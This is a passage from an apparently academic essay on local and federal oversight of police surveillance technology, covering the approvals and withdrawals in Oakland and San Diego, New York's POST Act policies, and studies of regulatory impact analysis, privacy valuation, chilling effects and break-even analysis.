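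Walton had an interest in defending the court, and a high rate of changes does not show that the changes were right. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. Its lawyers can question what an application contains, but no one is there on the target's behalf to point out what the FBI left out. A city council that relies on a police department's own impact report has a similar problem, although its hearings are public.

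### Changes short of refusal in Oakland

In local government, the closest equivalent to the foreign intelligence court's drafts is the minutes of advisory boards. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, a volunteer board, has often attached conditions to its support. In March 2020 it backed a police policy on live-stream cameras after adding a requirement for written notice whenever officers used the cameras to watch protests or other constitutionally protected activity. That June it approved the police drone policy on condition that the city buy a drone with only the capabilities the policy allowed. This condition strengthens the policy because a rule against using a drone's microphone, for example, is much easier to enforce if the drone has no microphone.

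Michael Ford, who managed parking and mobility programmes for Oakland's transport department, describes a similar effect from the proposer's side. In *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California*, Ford says the ordinance's required topics made staff and vendors address "areas we might have overlooked", and that the commission's feedback on policies was useful. Ford also says the commission's endorsement helped the proposals pass the council unanimously. The campaigners chose this testimonial, and parking technology is an easier case than police surveillance. Still, the council voted after the commission had commented on the drafts, which is the pattern Walton described.

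A more substantial change came in Chinatown, where a proposed $75,000 grant involving the Chamber of Commerce would have put cameras on private property and shared the footage with the police. Commissioners objected in March 2020 that the programme was contrary to the ordinance's aims of transparency and public oversight. The debate ran over several meetings. After the commission indicated that it could not recommend the grant, the sponsors withdrew the proposal, and the city put the money into street lighting. The council never voted on the cameras, so the case would not appear in any tally as an approval or a refusal, but it is good evidence that an advisory body can stop a project.

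The figures for cell-site simulators are weaker. These devices imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect and reveal their location. At a commission meeting in February 2020, a member of the public said that Oakland's police had used them dozens of times in 2007, when the city had no policy on them, and only three times since the ordinance passed in 2018. Oversight may explain part of the fall, as the speaker claimed, but the comparison skips the eleven years in between, when much else changed. Fidler notes that federal courts took more than ten years to begin ruling consistently that police need a warrant for such devices. A warrant requirement alone could have made them much less attractive to police. Yearly figures from 2007 to 2020 would show whether use fell before the ordinance.

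### San Diego approves its cameras

San Diego's council refused a major police technology three years after approving it. The dispute began with an earlier network. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) is a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), which campaigned against the cameras. It reports that the city agreed about a decade ago to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors and cameras, which the Sustainability Department had promoted as a way to study traffic and parking. Police realised more than a year later that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes. After protests, the whole camera system stopped operating in late summer 2020.

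San Diego passed its surveillance ordinance in 2022, and the police soon proposed a new network of 500 streetlight cameras with licence plate readers. The Privacy Advisory Board recommended against it. The council approved the use of both technologies on 1 August 2023, as the San Diego Police Department (2023) announced the same day. Many activists who had opposed the first network also opposed this one, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). The council approved the contract on 14 November. According to the department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023), this followed nearly eight months of discussion, and the two technologies were the first the city authorised under the ordinance.

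The first serious failure came within about six weeks. Outside agencies accessed the plate reader data nearly 13,000 times without authorisation between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024, according to Tamrat in San Diego's Voice & Viewpoint newspaper. In a statement carried by KPBS (2025), the local public broadcaster, Mayor Todd Gloria blamed a configuration error that he said had briefly let law enforcement agencies within California search the database. He said the city had since shut off the feature and begun weekly audits. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a compilation of press reports and official statements, includes the Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) among the agencies that searched the data, although Gloria also said that the city did not share plate data with federal immigration agencies.

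Before launch, someone could have logged in from an outside agency's account and tried a search. That kind of test, which the advisory board's guide now recommends, might have caught this error.

Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader* announced the city's 2025 review, and its headline shows that the mayor's office supported the plate readers. Tamrat reports that on 9 December, after nearly six hours of testimony and debate, the council voted 5–3 to keep all 54 of the police department's surveillance technologies. According to 10News, every member accepted that plate readers helped solve crimes, but several worried that the Trump administration would use the data against immigrants.

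One vote therefore produced 54 approvals. San Diego's approval rate depends on whether that vote counts as one decision or 54, and this choice affects the rate more than anything in the police department's reports.

### San Diego withdraws its approval

As late as mid-2026, a majority of the San Diego City Council was still voting to continue the Flock contract (PANA, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*, 2026, republished from KPBS). The contract lost its majority on 13 October, when Councilmember Stephen Whitburn came out against it (McWhinney, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*, 2026). Whitburn feared the data could help federal immigration enforcement. Eight days later, the council's budget committee voted unanimously to advance the cancellation (McWhinney, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*, 2026).

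On 12 November the news site Voice of San Diego reported that police internal affairs investigators had used plate reader data in 2025 to search for an officer's personal car and the car of a domestic violence victim with whom they suspected the officer of having a sexual relationship. According to the Dispute Index, the search did not place the two cars together. The department said its policy allowed such searches and that internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct investigations. The police union objected to the use of the readers in non-criminal cases. After the report, Councilmember Raul Campillo withdrew support for the programme and Councilmember Marni von Wilpert called for a pause.

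If the department was right about its policy, the council had already approved rules that allowed these searches. Members may have read the policy and accepted this use, but it seems more likely that they had not noticed it was possible, because opinion shifted quickly after a reporter described a real case.

On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to withdraw authorisation for the plate readers, then 5–2 to withdraw it for the streetlight cameras. Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*, explains that Councilmember Henry Foster III added the second item because the city could not separate the two systems in its contract, worth nearly $12 million. The streetlight cameras might have kept their authorisation if they had not shared a contract with the plate readers. Campillo and Vivian Moreno voted against the streetlight item, and von Wilpert and Jen Campbell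 were absent for both votes. The council had approved 54 technologies eleven months earlier, and these votes withdrew two of those approvals.

Mayor Gloria could have vetoed the council's decision, as Bowen (2026) pointed out in October in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*. Gloria had defended the plate readers for years but said he would respect the decision and not veto either action, according to The Dispute Index.

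By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. Flock confirmed on 20 November that it had deactivated its services and disconnected them from the streetlights. PANA reports that the police will keep data they had already saved as evidence and that the city is working with Flock to erase the rest. The cameras were still on their poles after the vote. Ubicquia, which supplied them, is to remove them at no cost to the city.

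### The ordinance or the backlash

The ordinance let opponents challenge the council's authorisation as well as the contract. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) describes the yearly review as the council's chance to renegotiate, cancel or change what it has authorised. San Diego's council could withdraw the authorisation and leave officials to deal with the contract afterwards, whereas opponents in a city without such a law would usually have to persuade the council to break the contract or wait for it to expire.

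But the same procedure had produced the opposite result in December 2025, when members already knew about the 13,000 unauthorised searches and had heard hours of testimony about immigration enforcement. Most of the later changes came from outside the review. In July 2026, the Los Angeles police announced that they would stop working with Flock over concerns about how it used data (Balc, 2026, *After Flock Safety backlash, San Diego could become largest city*). By autumn, anger at the company had influenced the midterm elections and led cities across the country to drop it. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, link the San Diego vote to members who changed their minds as concern grew about privacy and police abuse.

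Cities have also switched cameras off without an ordinance like San Diego's. San Diego switched off its own in 2020, two years before it had the ordinance. Quincy's police had already turned off their Flock cameras when the city council voted to require hearings. Los Angeles is a less useful comparison because Flock was only one of several plate-reader suppliers there.

The backlash therefore better explains why the votes changed. The ordinance probably made it easier to act on them, but how much easier is uncertain. Comparing how quickly cities with and without ordinances dropped Flock would help show how much, provided the comparison accounted for cities with strong privacy campaigns being more likely to pass an ordinance. In San Diego, for example, the TRUST SD Coalition of civil rights, immigrant and privacy groups formed during the fight over the first streetlights, campaigned for the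 ordinance, and then led the local campaign against Flock.

This fits the theory of political control, but it suggests that such control may work less well against diffuse harm. The license plate readers had been recording the movements of ordinary drivers since 2024, and that alone did not persuade a majority to oppose them. The members who changed sides in the final weeks did so because of harms to identifiable people: immigrants whom federal agents might trace, and a domestic violence victim whose car the police had looked up.

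## What the justification documents contain

Approval rates give little information about what the reviewed documents contain. Economists have checked a few hundred federal impact analyses for basic elements, such as an estimate of benefits or a comparison with alternatives. Fewer people have studied surveillance documents, but those who have done so examined the wording and the departments' omissions more closely.

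### Checklists for federal rules

In *Assessing regulatory impact analyses* (2000), the economist Robert Hahn and his team scored the analyses for 48 major health, safety and environmental rules from 1996 to 1999. They turned Executive Order 12866 and the budget office's guidelines into a list of questions. One researcher answered the questions for each rule, another checked the answers against the same documents, and the two discussed any differences. The two researchers rarely disagreed, because most of the questions were easy. For example, an agency got credit for discussing alternatives if it mentioned that any existed. The team also judged whether the agency had considered the most important alternatives, but left those answers out of the published summary because they were too subjective.

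Agencies often omitted even basic information. They stated net benefits for only 29% of the rules and mentioned no alternatives for 27%. Only 56% of the rules had an executive summary.

Two related projects applied similar checks to other documents. In *Improving Regulation* (2000), Hahn and Litan told a congressional subcommittee about 72 final rules that researchers had scored using the Federal Register, the official journal in which agencies announce rules. In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), Hahn and Dudley checked 74 EPA analyses dating back to 1982.

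| Scorecard | Documents | Stated net benefits | Considered alternatives | Put numbers on alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn | 48 analyses from several agencies, 1996–99 | 29% | 73% | 31% (costs and benefits) |
| Hahn and Litan | 72 Federal Register notices, 1996–98 | – | 43% | 11% |
| Hahn and Dudley | 74 EPA analyses, 1982–99 | 31% | 81% | 46% (net benefits or cost-effectiveness) |

Most of the gaps are on the benefit side. All 74 EPA analyses gave a dollar figure for at least some costs, but only about half gave one for any benefits. Pollution rules impose costs on companies that keep accounts, while the benefits are often small reductions in risk for millions of people. With surveillance proposals, the harms are harder to measure, because police can count recovered cars but the harm is a small one to each driver who passes a camera. If police departments, like the EPA, tend to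 leave out what is hard to measure, their reports will omit harms more often than benefits.

An agency may leave out a number because nobody knows it, and the executive orders allow for that. Hahn and Dudley therefore looked for numbers the EPA could easily have supplied. In 39 analyses the agency had priced at least some costs and some benefits, but in 16 of these it never calculated the difference. In two others it estimated how many lives a rule would save but didn't multiply that number by the standard dollar value for a life saved. The 16 missing differences are weaker evidence of neglect than these two omissions, because an agency that has priced only a few of the benefits might reasonably decline to publish a misleading total.

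The EPA's analyses did not become more complete with practice. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reports that the average analysis included 30.0 of 76 listed items up to the end of 1990 and 30.5 afterwards. The agency stated net benefits more often over time but analysed alternatives less. The share of its analyses that put a dollar cost on an alternative fell from 78% under Reagan to 43% under Clinton. If White House reviewers had regularly insisted on the missing items, the scores should have risen. The EPA seems to have expected little trouble from an incomplete file, unlike the organisations in Edelman's account of symbolic compliance, which keep complete files to protect themselves.

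European documents had larger gaps. Hahn and Tetlock compared the EPA scores with Renda's 2006 study of 70 European Commission impact assessments. The Commission gave a best estimate of total costs in 19% of its assessments, and the EPA did so in 65%. For total benefits, the figures were 13% and 22%. The two studies used different scorers and standards, so the exact differences mean little. The Commission's assessments became less complete each year from 2003 to 2005.

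Missing numbers also distort estimates of how many rules are worth having. Hahn and Litan reported that fewer than half of 168 rules from 1981 to mid-1996 passed a benefit-cost test using the government's own figures. Hahn and Tetlock found that only 14 of a later set of 95 rules would probably fail. The later set included only rules for which agencies had priced a substantial part of both the costs and the benefits, so it excluded rules with large but unpriced benefits. This may explain much of the difference.

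An analysis can score well and still be unsound. The EPA's analysis of its ozone standard did very well on Hahn and Dudley's checklist, but critics found that the agency had not substantiated its cost estimates and had ignored ozone's role in blocking ultraviolet light. Some good analyses score badly because they cover rules that only require companies to disclose information, and the benefits of such rules are very hard to measure. A missing comparison of alternatives is harder to excuse, since a reviewer cannot choose an option that the agency never described.

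### Grades for quality

A checklist scores a careful estimate the same as a careless one. In *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, Ellig and McLaughlin (2012) tried to grade quality instead. In *A New Measure of the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, published in The Regulatory Review, they present their method as a middle way between checklists, which cover many rules in little depth, and case studies, which cover a few in detail.

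Nine researchers read the major rules that agencies proposed in 2008 and gave each up to five points on each of 12 criteria, for a maximum of 60. The working paper, Ellig and McLaughlin (2010), lists scores for 45 of the rules. Four criteria concerned openness, meaning how easily an interested citizen could find, follow and verify the analysis. Four concerned the agency's analysis of the outcomes it wanted, the problem it was solving, the alternatives, and the costs and benefits. The last four concerned use, including whether the agency seemed to have relied on the analysis and whether it planned to measure the results.

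A Labor Department rule on crane safety shows how the grading works. The department earned full marks for stating that it wanted fewer deaths and accidents and for saying how to measure them. It earned one point out of five for explaining how the rule would reduce them, because it mostly just asserted that its own analysis had shown the rule would do so. Checking whether the department had quantified any benefits would not have revealed this weakness.

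The average score was 27 out of 60. A fuel economy rule scored highest, at 43, and a Social Security rule about the time and place of hearings scored lowest, at 7. Budget rules, which set out how the government will spend money or charge fees, averaged 17, while all other rules averaged 32. Agencies often treated budget rules as already decided by Congress, so they wrote little about the rules' likely effects.

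Agencies scored best on making their documents accessible and worst on planning to check later whether a rule worked. That weakness probably affects the rest of the document, because an agency has less reason to forecast carefully if nobody will compare the forecast with what happened. San Diego's yearly surveillance reports at least provide an opportunity to make that comparison.

*Continuity, change, and priorities* (Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall, 2012) extended the scoring into the Obama administration, covering rules proposed in 2009 and 2010. Quality was still generally low and varied widely, and budget rules still scored much worse than others. The project eventually graded 130 major rules that set requirements for people or companies.

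Grading an analysis takes more judgement than using a checklist, so Ellig and McLaughlin trained their team on shared examples and published notes justifying every score. They did not verify the agencies' data or redo the calculations. One EPA air pollution rule scored fairly well for its treatment of uncertainty, although Fraas had documented significant flaws in how the agency handled uncertainty in such rules.

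### New York's police policies

Federal agencies often left out required items. New York's police department covered nearly all the headings the law required but wrote little of substance under many of them.

The city's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act became law in July 2020. It requires the department to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology, take public comments and then issue a final version. The council does not vote on the technology, and nobody has to find that its benefits outweigh its harms. The act is therefore a documentation requirement, like the federal law on privacy impact assessments. An inspector general for the police, in the city's Department of Investigation, audits compliance.

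The department published 36 draft policies in January 2021 and the final versions that April. In November 2022 the inspector general reported that the policies largely met the terms of the act but contained too little information for the public. The department had repeated many generic passages from one policy to the next and grouped several technologies under a single policy.

If the same retention rule governs ten databases, their ten policies should describe it in the same words. But a drone and a face recognition system create different risks, so a description of risk that fits both will not help a reader judge either one.

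Grouping also lets an agency buy a new device later without writing a separate policy for it, if the device fits an existing group. When the police brought back a four-legged robot in 2023, they treated it as covered by their policy on "situational awareness cameras". Residents who read that policy in 2021 would not have learned that the police might send a walking robot into a building.

Some of the vagueness was due to the act's wording. Departments had to address possible disparate impacts of the *policy* on protected groups, though most readers would want to know about the impacts of the technology. A department could meet the requirement as written by pointing out that its rules forbid discrimination.

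In 2025 the council amended the law to require separate policies for distinct technologies and more detail about the outside agencies that receive data. The department must also give the inspector general an itemised list of its surveillance tools. The list may be the most useful change, because an auditor cannot tell from the policies alone which tools have no policy.

Edelman's theory predicts complete, similar documents that are vague about harm, and the evidence here does resemble that. The theory also predicts that the department's conduct stayed much the same, but the policies alone cannot show whether it did.

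### Public objections in official records

A more specific policy can still leave out what the public said about the technology. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that official records of consultation systematically leave it out. They studied 22 documents about three public programmes: a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; Project Green Light, a Detroit camera programme to which police added face recognition; and Oakland's surveillance ordinance. Most of the documents are official, such as contracts, evaluations and policies, but the researchers included some from community groups to compare what residents had said with what officials wrote down.

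They read each document for five things. Their worked example comes from Allegheny County's 2019 FAQ, in which the county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" throughout the project and that it had sought input at various meetings, including six about the project.

| Category | What the researchers looked for | What they found in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether residents appear in quotations, paraphrase or statistics, or not at all | The county speaks, and no resident or affected family does |
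| Input language | The words for what residents contributed, such as feedback, opposition or refusal | The word "priority" and a number of meetings |
| Decision language | The reasons officials give for their decisions | None here, though elsewhere the county appeals to accuracy |
| Structural position | Whether the public's views are central to the document or in an appendix | A prominent place |
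| Absence markers | Views that other sources record and the official document omits | Everything people said at the meetings |

According to a separate evaluation of the tool, the county consulted its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records the tool scores do not appear as participants in any of the 22 documents. Other researchers had spoken to affected families and recorded their basic objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county accepted, rejected or acknowledged that objection as a reason to change the design.

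According to one account, official records preserve the kinds of public input that do not constrain the institution. The proposed explanation, called the "legibility trap", is that an agency decides before consulting anyone which categories it will use to record the results, such as attendance figures or comments on features. A resident's objection that the system should not exist fits none of these categories. Even if everyone involved acts in good faith, the objection can go unrecorded while the agency truthfully reports that it consulted the public.

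Pandey and Saxena argue that Oakland partly escapes the trap because of what its ordinance requires. The city council may not approve a technology until it has considered the privacy commission's recommendation and found that the benefits outweigh the costs, whereas Allegheny County described consultation it had already done. Pandey and Saxena also credit the yearly reports and the commission's independence from the police. However, the city did not always comply, as shown by a lawsuit over documents the police had not supplied.

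The Allegheny example is persuasive, but the study cannot show how common the pattern is. Pandey and Saxena chose three American cases for their differences, and all three had organised opposition. Both coded every document and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not report how often they had agreed beforehand. This matters most for absence markers, which depend on a judgement about what officials should have written down. Pandey and Saxena defend their method as normal in interpretive research, but they recommend that later studies use more coders, explicit rules and reliability statistics. They also suggest using computers to look for the same patterns of wording across the 25 jurisdictions that had surveillance ordinances by 2021.

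Some of the paper's evidence fits its conclusion poorly. Its source for the testimony against face recognition in Detroit is a public radio report of the council meeting, which quotes an opponent. A news report is weak evidence of how the city itself records dissent. In Oakland, the privacy commission objected to the proposed Chinatown cameras at meetings in 2020, and the sponsors withdrew the plan. The 22 documents include commission minutes from that period, so at least one official body kept records of meetings at which objections stopped a project. Oakland has the strongest legal protections of the cases studied, so this narrows the claim but doesn't refute it.

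### An analysis written after the choice

An agency can also shape a document by leaving out an option it has already rejected. Resources for the Future, a research institute that had brought together supporters and critics of benefit-cost analysis, published two case studies of this in a 2009 volume.

Wagner's case study concerns the Clean Air Interstate Rule of March 2005, which required power plants in the eastern United States to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 70% and nitrogen oxide emissions by 60% by 2015. *The Clean Air Interstate Rule*, another chapter in the volume, gives the EPA's estimate that the benefits it could quantify would exceed the costs by $80 billion to $100 billion in 2015. Most of the benefits would come from fewer deaths and better health.

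Wagner objects that the EPA's analysis served mainly to promote the agency's decision and did little to scrutinise it. Other critics of impact analysis often complain that it lets the White House weaken rules or lets economists delay them. The rule's very large net benefit is a reason to prefer it to no rule, but it does not answer Wagner's objection, because a stricter limit or an earlier deadline might have been better still.

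*The mathematics of mercury* (O'Neill, 2009) examines a companion rule on mercury from coal-fired power plants, for which the order of events is clearer. Observers had expected the EPA to require cuts of about 90% by the end of 2007, and a working group was studying such a standard. In spring 2003, a senior political appointee told staff to develop a trading scheme with later deadlines instead. The change surprised the agency's economists, who had to produce an analysis to support it. The full analysis came out only in March 2005, alongside the final rule.

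In that analysis the EPA compared its trading scheme with two alternatives, a scheme with slightly different caps and the complete elimination of these emissions. It left out the standard that the working group had studied. It also estimated effects for 2020, by which time the stricter standard would have been in force for over a decade, so the analysis excluded the harm from waiting. O'Neill estimates that harm at $19.5 billion in lost future earnings for children exposed to mercury before birth, assuming a delay of 15 years. O'Neill acknowledges that the figure is rough, but any reasonable estimate would have been more informative than leaving the delay out.

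This analysis would score well on a checklist, because the EPA put dollar values on costs and benefits and considered more than one alternative. The agency published estimates that the rule would cost $848 million a year by 2020 and bring at most $3 million in benefits, but adopted it anyway. A federal court struck the rule down in 2008. The case left O'Neill with less faith in benefit-cost analysis. A defender of the method could reply that the EPA applied it poorly, and that outsiders could see what was missing because the agency published its baseline and list of options.

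### Whether better analysis changes decisions

Rules with better analysis contained more signs that the agency had used it, as Ellig and McLaughlin found for 2008. About 20% of the proposed rules contained evidence that the analysis had influenced a significant decision, and more than 40% contained no evidence that the agency had used it.

This correlation is weak evidence that a better document leads to a better decision. The same people graded quality and use, and a well-run agency may both write good analyses and use them for other reasons. The evidence of use also came from the agencies' own documents, in which officials could credit the analysis with a choice they had already made. But the figures may be too low, because economists sometimes persuade an agency to drop a bad idea before anyone writes it down.

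Farrow's study of 69 rules proposed between 1967 and 1991 compared the rules the government rejected with those it adopted. If review worked well, the rejected rules should have cost much more per life saved. Hahn and Tetlock report that the rejected rules cost only slightly more, and that final rules were no more cost-effective than proposed ones. This is one reason they doubt that analysis has changed many decisions.

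They still want more analysis, arguing that it is cheap and may deter bad rules. An average analysis of a major rule cost about $700,000 and its White House review about $20,000, so a hundred rules a year would cost about $72 million. The 14 rules in their sample that failed a benefit-cost test had combined net costs of $2.8 billion, or about $250 million for each year of the sample. Stopping those rules would have saved more than three times the annual cost of analysis and review.

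But the government had already adopted those 14 rules despite their analyses. Hahn and Tetlock think better review could achieve the saving, so the saving cannot show that the existing review was worth its cost. To argue that it was, they rely on their belief that analysis has added at least a billion dollars a year to the net benefits of many proposals, which they admit they cannot prove. Their figures also imply that the government spent about 35 times as much on writing an analysis as on checking it.

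Officials who work with these documents tend to value them. GAO's *Regulatory Reform*, a 1998 report from Congress's audit office, found that agencies had used 12 of 20 analyses for purposes such as finding the most cost-effective of several similar options. Only one of the 20 had been independently peer reviewed. Hahn and Tetlock also describe a 1997 study in which Morgenstern asked EPA economists about 12 rules. All of them said analysis had improved the rule, lowering its cost in every case and raising its benefits in five. The economists had taken part in the work they were judging. Some added that analysis had settled details, such as how strict a limit should be, but had not changed how the agency saw the problem.

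The removal of lead from petrol is stronger evidence, because officials changed their minds. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to scrap the EPA's rule, but adopted a much stricter programme than it had inherited after analysts estimated that tighter limits would bring net benefits of $4 billion to $20 billion over four years, largely by lowering blood pressure in adults. Both the lead analysis and the flawed ozone analysis scored highly on Hahn and Dudley's checklist. The only evidence that the lead analysis mattered is that officials had said beforehand that they wanted the opposite result.

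## Measuring diffuse harms: valuation, experiments and surveys

A police department that proposes licence plate readers can state their exact price from the vendor's quotation. It has no such figure for the loss of privacy, so the council has to weigh a dollar amount against a written description. Economists have methods for putting a monetary value on such losses, but for privacy the estimates can differ more than tenfold.

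### Why costs have prices

Federal agencies often issue major rules without fully quantifying their costs and benefits. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, examined all 106 major rules issued from 2010 to 2013 and found that agencies had fully quantified both in only two. In 36 rules, agencies put a number on costs but none on benefits, in nine they did the reverse, and in eleven they quantified neither. Of 30 major rules from fiscal year 2023, 36.7% did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to a White House report cited in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

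Masur and Posner use school lunches to explain why benefits are harder to price than costs. Suppose a rule replaces a bag of crisps with an apple. The cost is roughly the difference in price multiplied by the number of children. The benefit depends on whether the children eat the apple and whether it makes them healthier, which is a problem of causation. It also depends on the value of extra energy or self-esteem, which have no market price. The harms of surveillance raise both problems. Nobody knows how many people will stay away from a clinic or a protest because a camera might record their car, and staying away has no market price either.

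Companies that must comply with a rule have an incentive to collect figures on what it will cost them. They send these figures to the agency, which risks losing in court if it ignores them. This helps explain why Masur and Posner found few large costs that agencies had failed to quantify. Drivers have no similar incentive to collect figures on how plate readers harm them.

Agencies blamed missing data or similar difficulties in 77 of the 106 rules and said in only nine that an effect was impossible to quantify in principle. Some of the missing data would have been easy to get. For example, the Department of Homeland Security said it could not estimate how long applicants for an immigration waiver had to wait abroad for the department's own decision.

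Hahn, who scored many of these analyses, has defended counting an unquantified benefit as zero, arguing that this encourages agencies to supply the number and that any other figure would be arbitrary. Masur and Posner reply that zero is more arbitrary than an informed guess. For instance, some people will use commercial drones to spy on strangers at home. No study can measure how often this will happen, but the expected harm is clearly above zero. A reviewer who leaves such harms out is counting them as zero, perhaps without noticing.

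### What people will pay and what they will accept

The usual way to value something without a market price is to find out what people would pay for it. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) describes how agencies do this for deaths. If people will pay at most $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, then 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies call this amount the value of a statistical life. They infer it from choices such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

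A second measure, willingness to accept, is the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. The two measures seem to give similar answers for small risks of death, according to Sunstein, but they give different answers for privacy.

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, tested this by giving gift cards to shoppers at a mall outside Pittsburgh, according to NDTV's *Web Privacy and How Consumers Let Down Their Guard*. Some shoppers received a $10 card and were offered another $2 to let the researchers see what they bought with it. About half refused. Other shoppers received a $12 card that linked their purchases to their names, and could exchange it for an anonymous $10 card. Only about one in ten did.

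Both groups had the same two options, an anonymous $10 card or a tracked $12 card. Half of the first group kept the anonymous card rather than gain $2, and nine-tenths of the second group kept the tracked card rather than give up $2 for anonymity. The order of the options also mattered. Among shoppers who chose without first holding either card, 42% took the anonymous card when it was described first and 27% when it was described second.

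Acquisti and colleagues point to loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The shoppers with the anonymous card thought of privacy as something they would lose, and the others thought of it as something they would have to buy. But the stakes were small, and a record of gift card purchases reveals much less than a record of where someone drives, so the experiment gives no usable price for a plate scan. It does show that a single price for privacy depends on how researchers ask the question, however carefully they measure it.

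The gap appears in surveys as well. For *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019), Winegar and Sunstein surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. The ratio is 16 to 1, whereas studies of other goods often find about 2 to 1. The answers were hypothetical, and few people know what companies do with their data, so both figures may be poor guides to the actual harm.

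Earlier studies had mostly measured one side or ignored the difference. Acquisti and colleagues cite one that estimated the value of protection against errors, improper access and secondary use of data at $30.49 to $44.62 per person. Others they cite put the value of freedom from telemarketing calls between a few cents and just over $30. Prince and Wallsten (2022), in *How Much Is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?*, asked people in the United States, Germany and four Latin American countries to choose between services with different prices and data practices. Germans valued privacy most. On average, respondents wanted several dollars a month to share their bank balance or fingerprints, but just under $2 to share their location.

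The right measure depends on whether residents already have a claim to the privacy. If a city has no plate readers, its drivers would be giving up privacy, so willingness to accept seems the better measure. Once the cameras are running, a survey is more likely to ask what people would pay to have them removed, and the answer will probably be much lower. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that the effect can reinforce itself, since people who feel they have little privacy value it less and then give more of it away. In San Francisco, police may use a technology for a year without a policy. A survey at the end of that year could find less harm simply because residents had got used to the technology.

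Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. Sunstein gives the example of wheelchair users who would pay $200 a year for independent access to public toilets. They might gain far more in welfare than the people bearing the cost would lose, even if their payments total less than that cost. Surveillance raises the same concern. Southerland argues that police use these technologies disproportionately against poor communities of colour, whose residents can afford to pay the least to avoid them.

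### Deterred reading and speech

Surveillance may also stop people from doing lawful things, which researchers call a chilling effect. The main difficulty is showing that surveillance caused the change in behavior, and two studies from 2016 approached this in different ways.

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency became front-page news. Penney tracked views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, and used less sensitive articles to account for general changes in Wikipedia's traffic. Views of the terrorism articles fell by about 20%, and the longer-term trend changed from growth to decline. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so this looks like a real loss. But Penney could not observe why people stopped reading, and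 public interest in terrorism might have been falling anyway.

An experiment can deal with that problem by assigning people at random. In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of 255 participants that the NSA monitors what citizens do online. All of them then saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State and said whether they would comment on, share or like it. The reminder made many participants less willing to express a view they thought was unpopular. The effect was strongest among people who considered the surveillance justified, so asking residents whether they approve of a camera system may miss some people whose behaviour the cameras change. However, participants only said what they would do, and they had just read an unusually direct warning.

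Neither study gives a dollar figure. Even if a city knew its cameras would deter 200 people a year from attending protests, it would still have to decide how much that mattered. Part of the loss also falls on people who were never under surveillance, because they hear fewer arguments. A survey asking people about their own data would not measure that part.

### Break-even analysis

An agency without a credible value for an effect can describe it and leave the decision to officials. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) outlines the view that combining numbers with descriptions is simply a value judgement for the president and political appointees, then discusses what analysts can add.

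The Department of Transportation relied on descriptions of unquantified benefits when it required rear-view cameras in new vehicles in 2014. It expected costs of $546 million to $620 million and quantified benefits of $265 million to $396 million. To justify the difference, it pointed out that many of the victims are very young children, that a parent is sometimes the driver, and that the cameras make parking easier. These are good reasons to value the rule above its quantified benefits, but the department could have given the same reasons for a shortfall of $2 billion. Sunstein, who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, notes that the department did not formally calculate how much the unquantified benefits would have to be worth.

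Break-even analysis supplies that calculation. For an unpriced harm that occurs many times, the formula is simple:

h* = NB / N

NB is the net benefit before counting the harm, N is the number of times the harm occurs, and h* is the average harm at which the project stops being worthwhile. For an unpriced benefit, the shortfall replaces NB.

The Justice Department used this method for rules on making toilets accessible to wheelchair users. For rooms with doors that open outwards, costs exceeded the monetised benefits by about $32.6 million a year. The department expected disabled people to use the newly accessible rooms 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if users valued the extra safety and independence, and the avoidance of humiliation, at just under 5 cents per use. Rooms with doors that open inwards would have far fewer users and cost more to alter, so their break-even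 value was about $2.20 per use. The department had no price for dignity, but few people would say that avoiding humiliation was worth less than 5 cents, although the $2.20 figure is more open to argument.

Sunstein wants agencies to support such judgements in one of three ways. The best is to find a lower or upper bound. For example, a rule against prison rape would cost about $470 million a year. If preventing one rape is worth at least $300,000, the rule breaks even by preventing about 1,570 of the estimated 160,000 rapes a year, or 1%. If an agency has no bound, it can compare the effect with something agencies have already priced. For instance, the value of a statistical life can serve as a ceiling for nonfatal injuries. Failing that, the agency can state what would have to be true for the benefits to justify the costs, and which facts it lacks.

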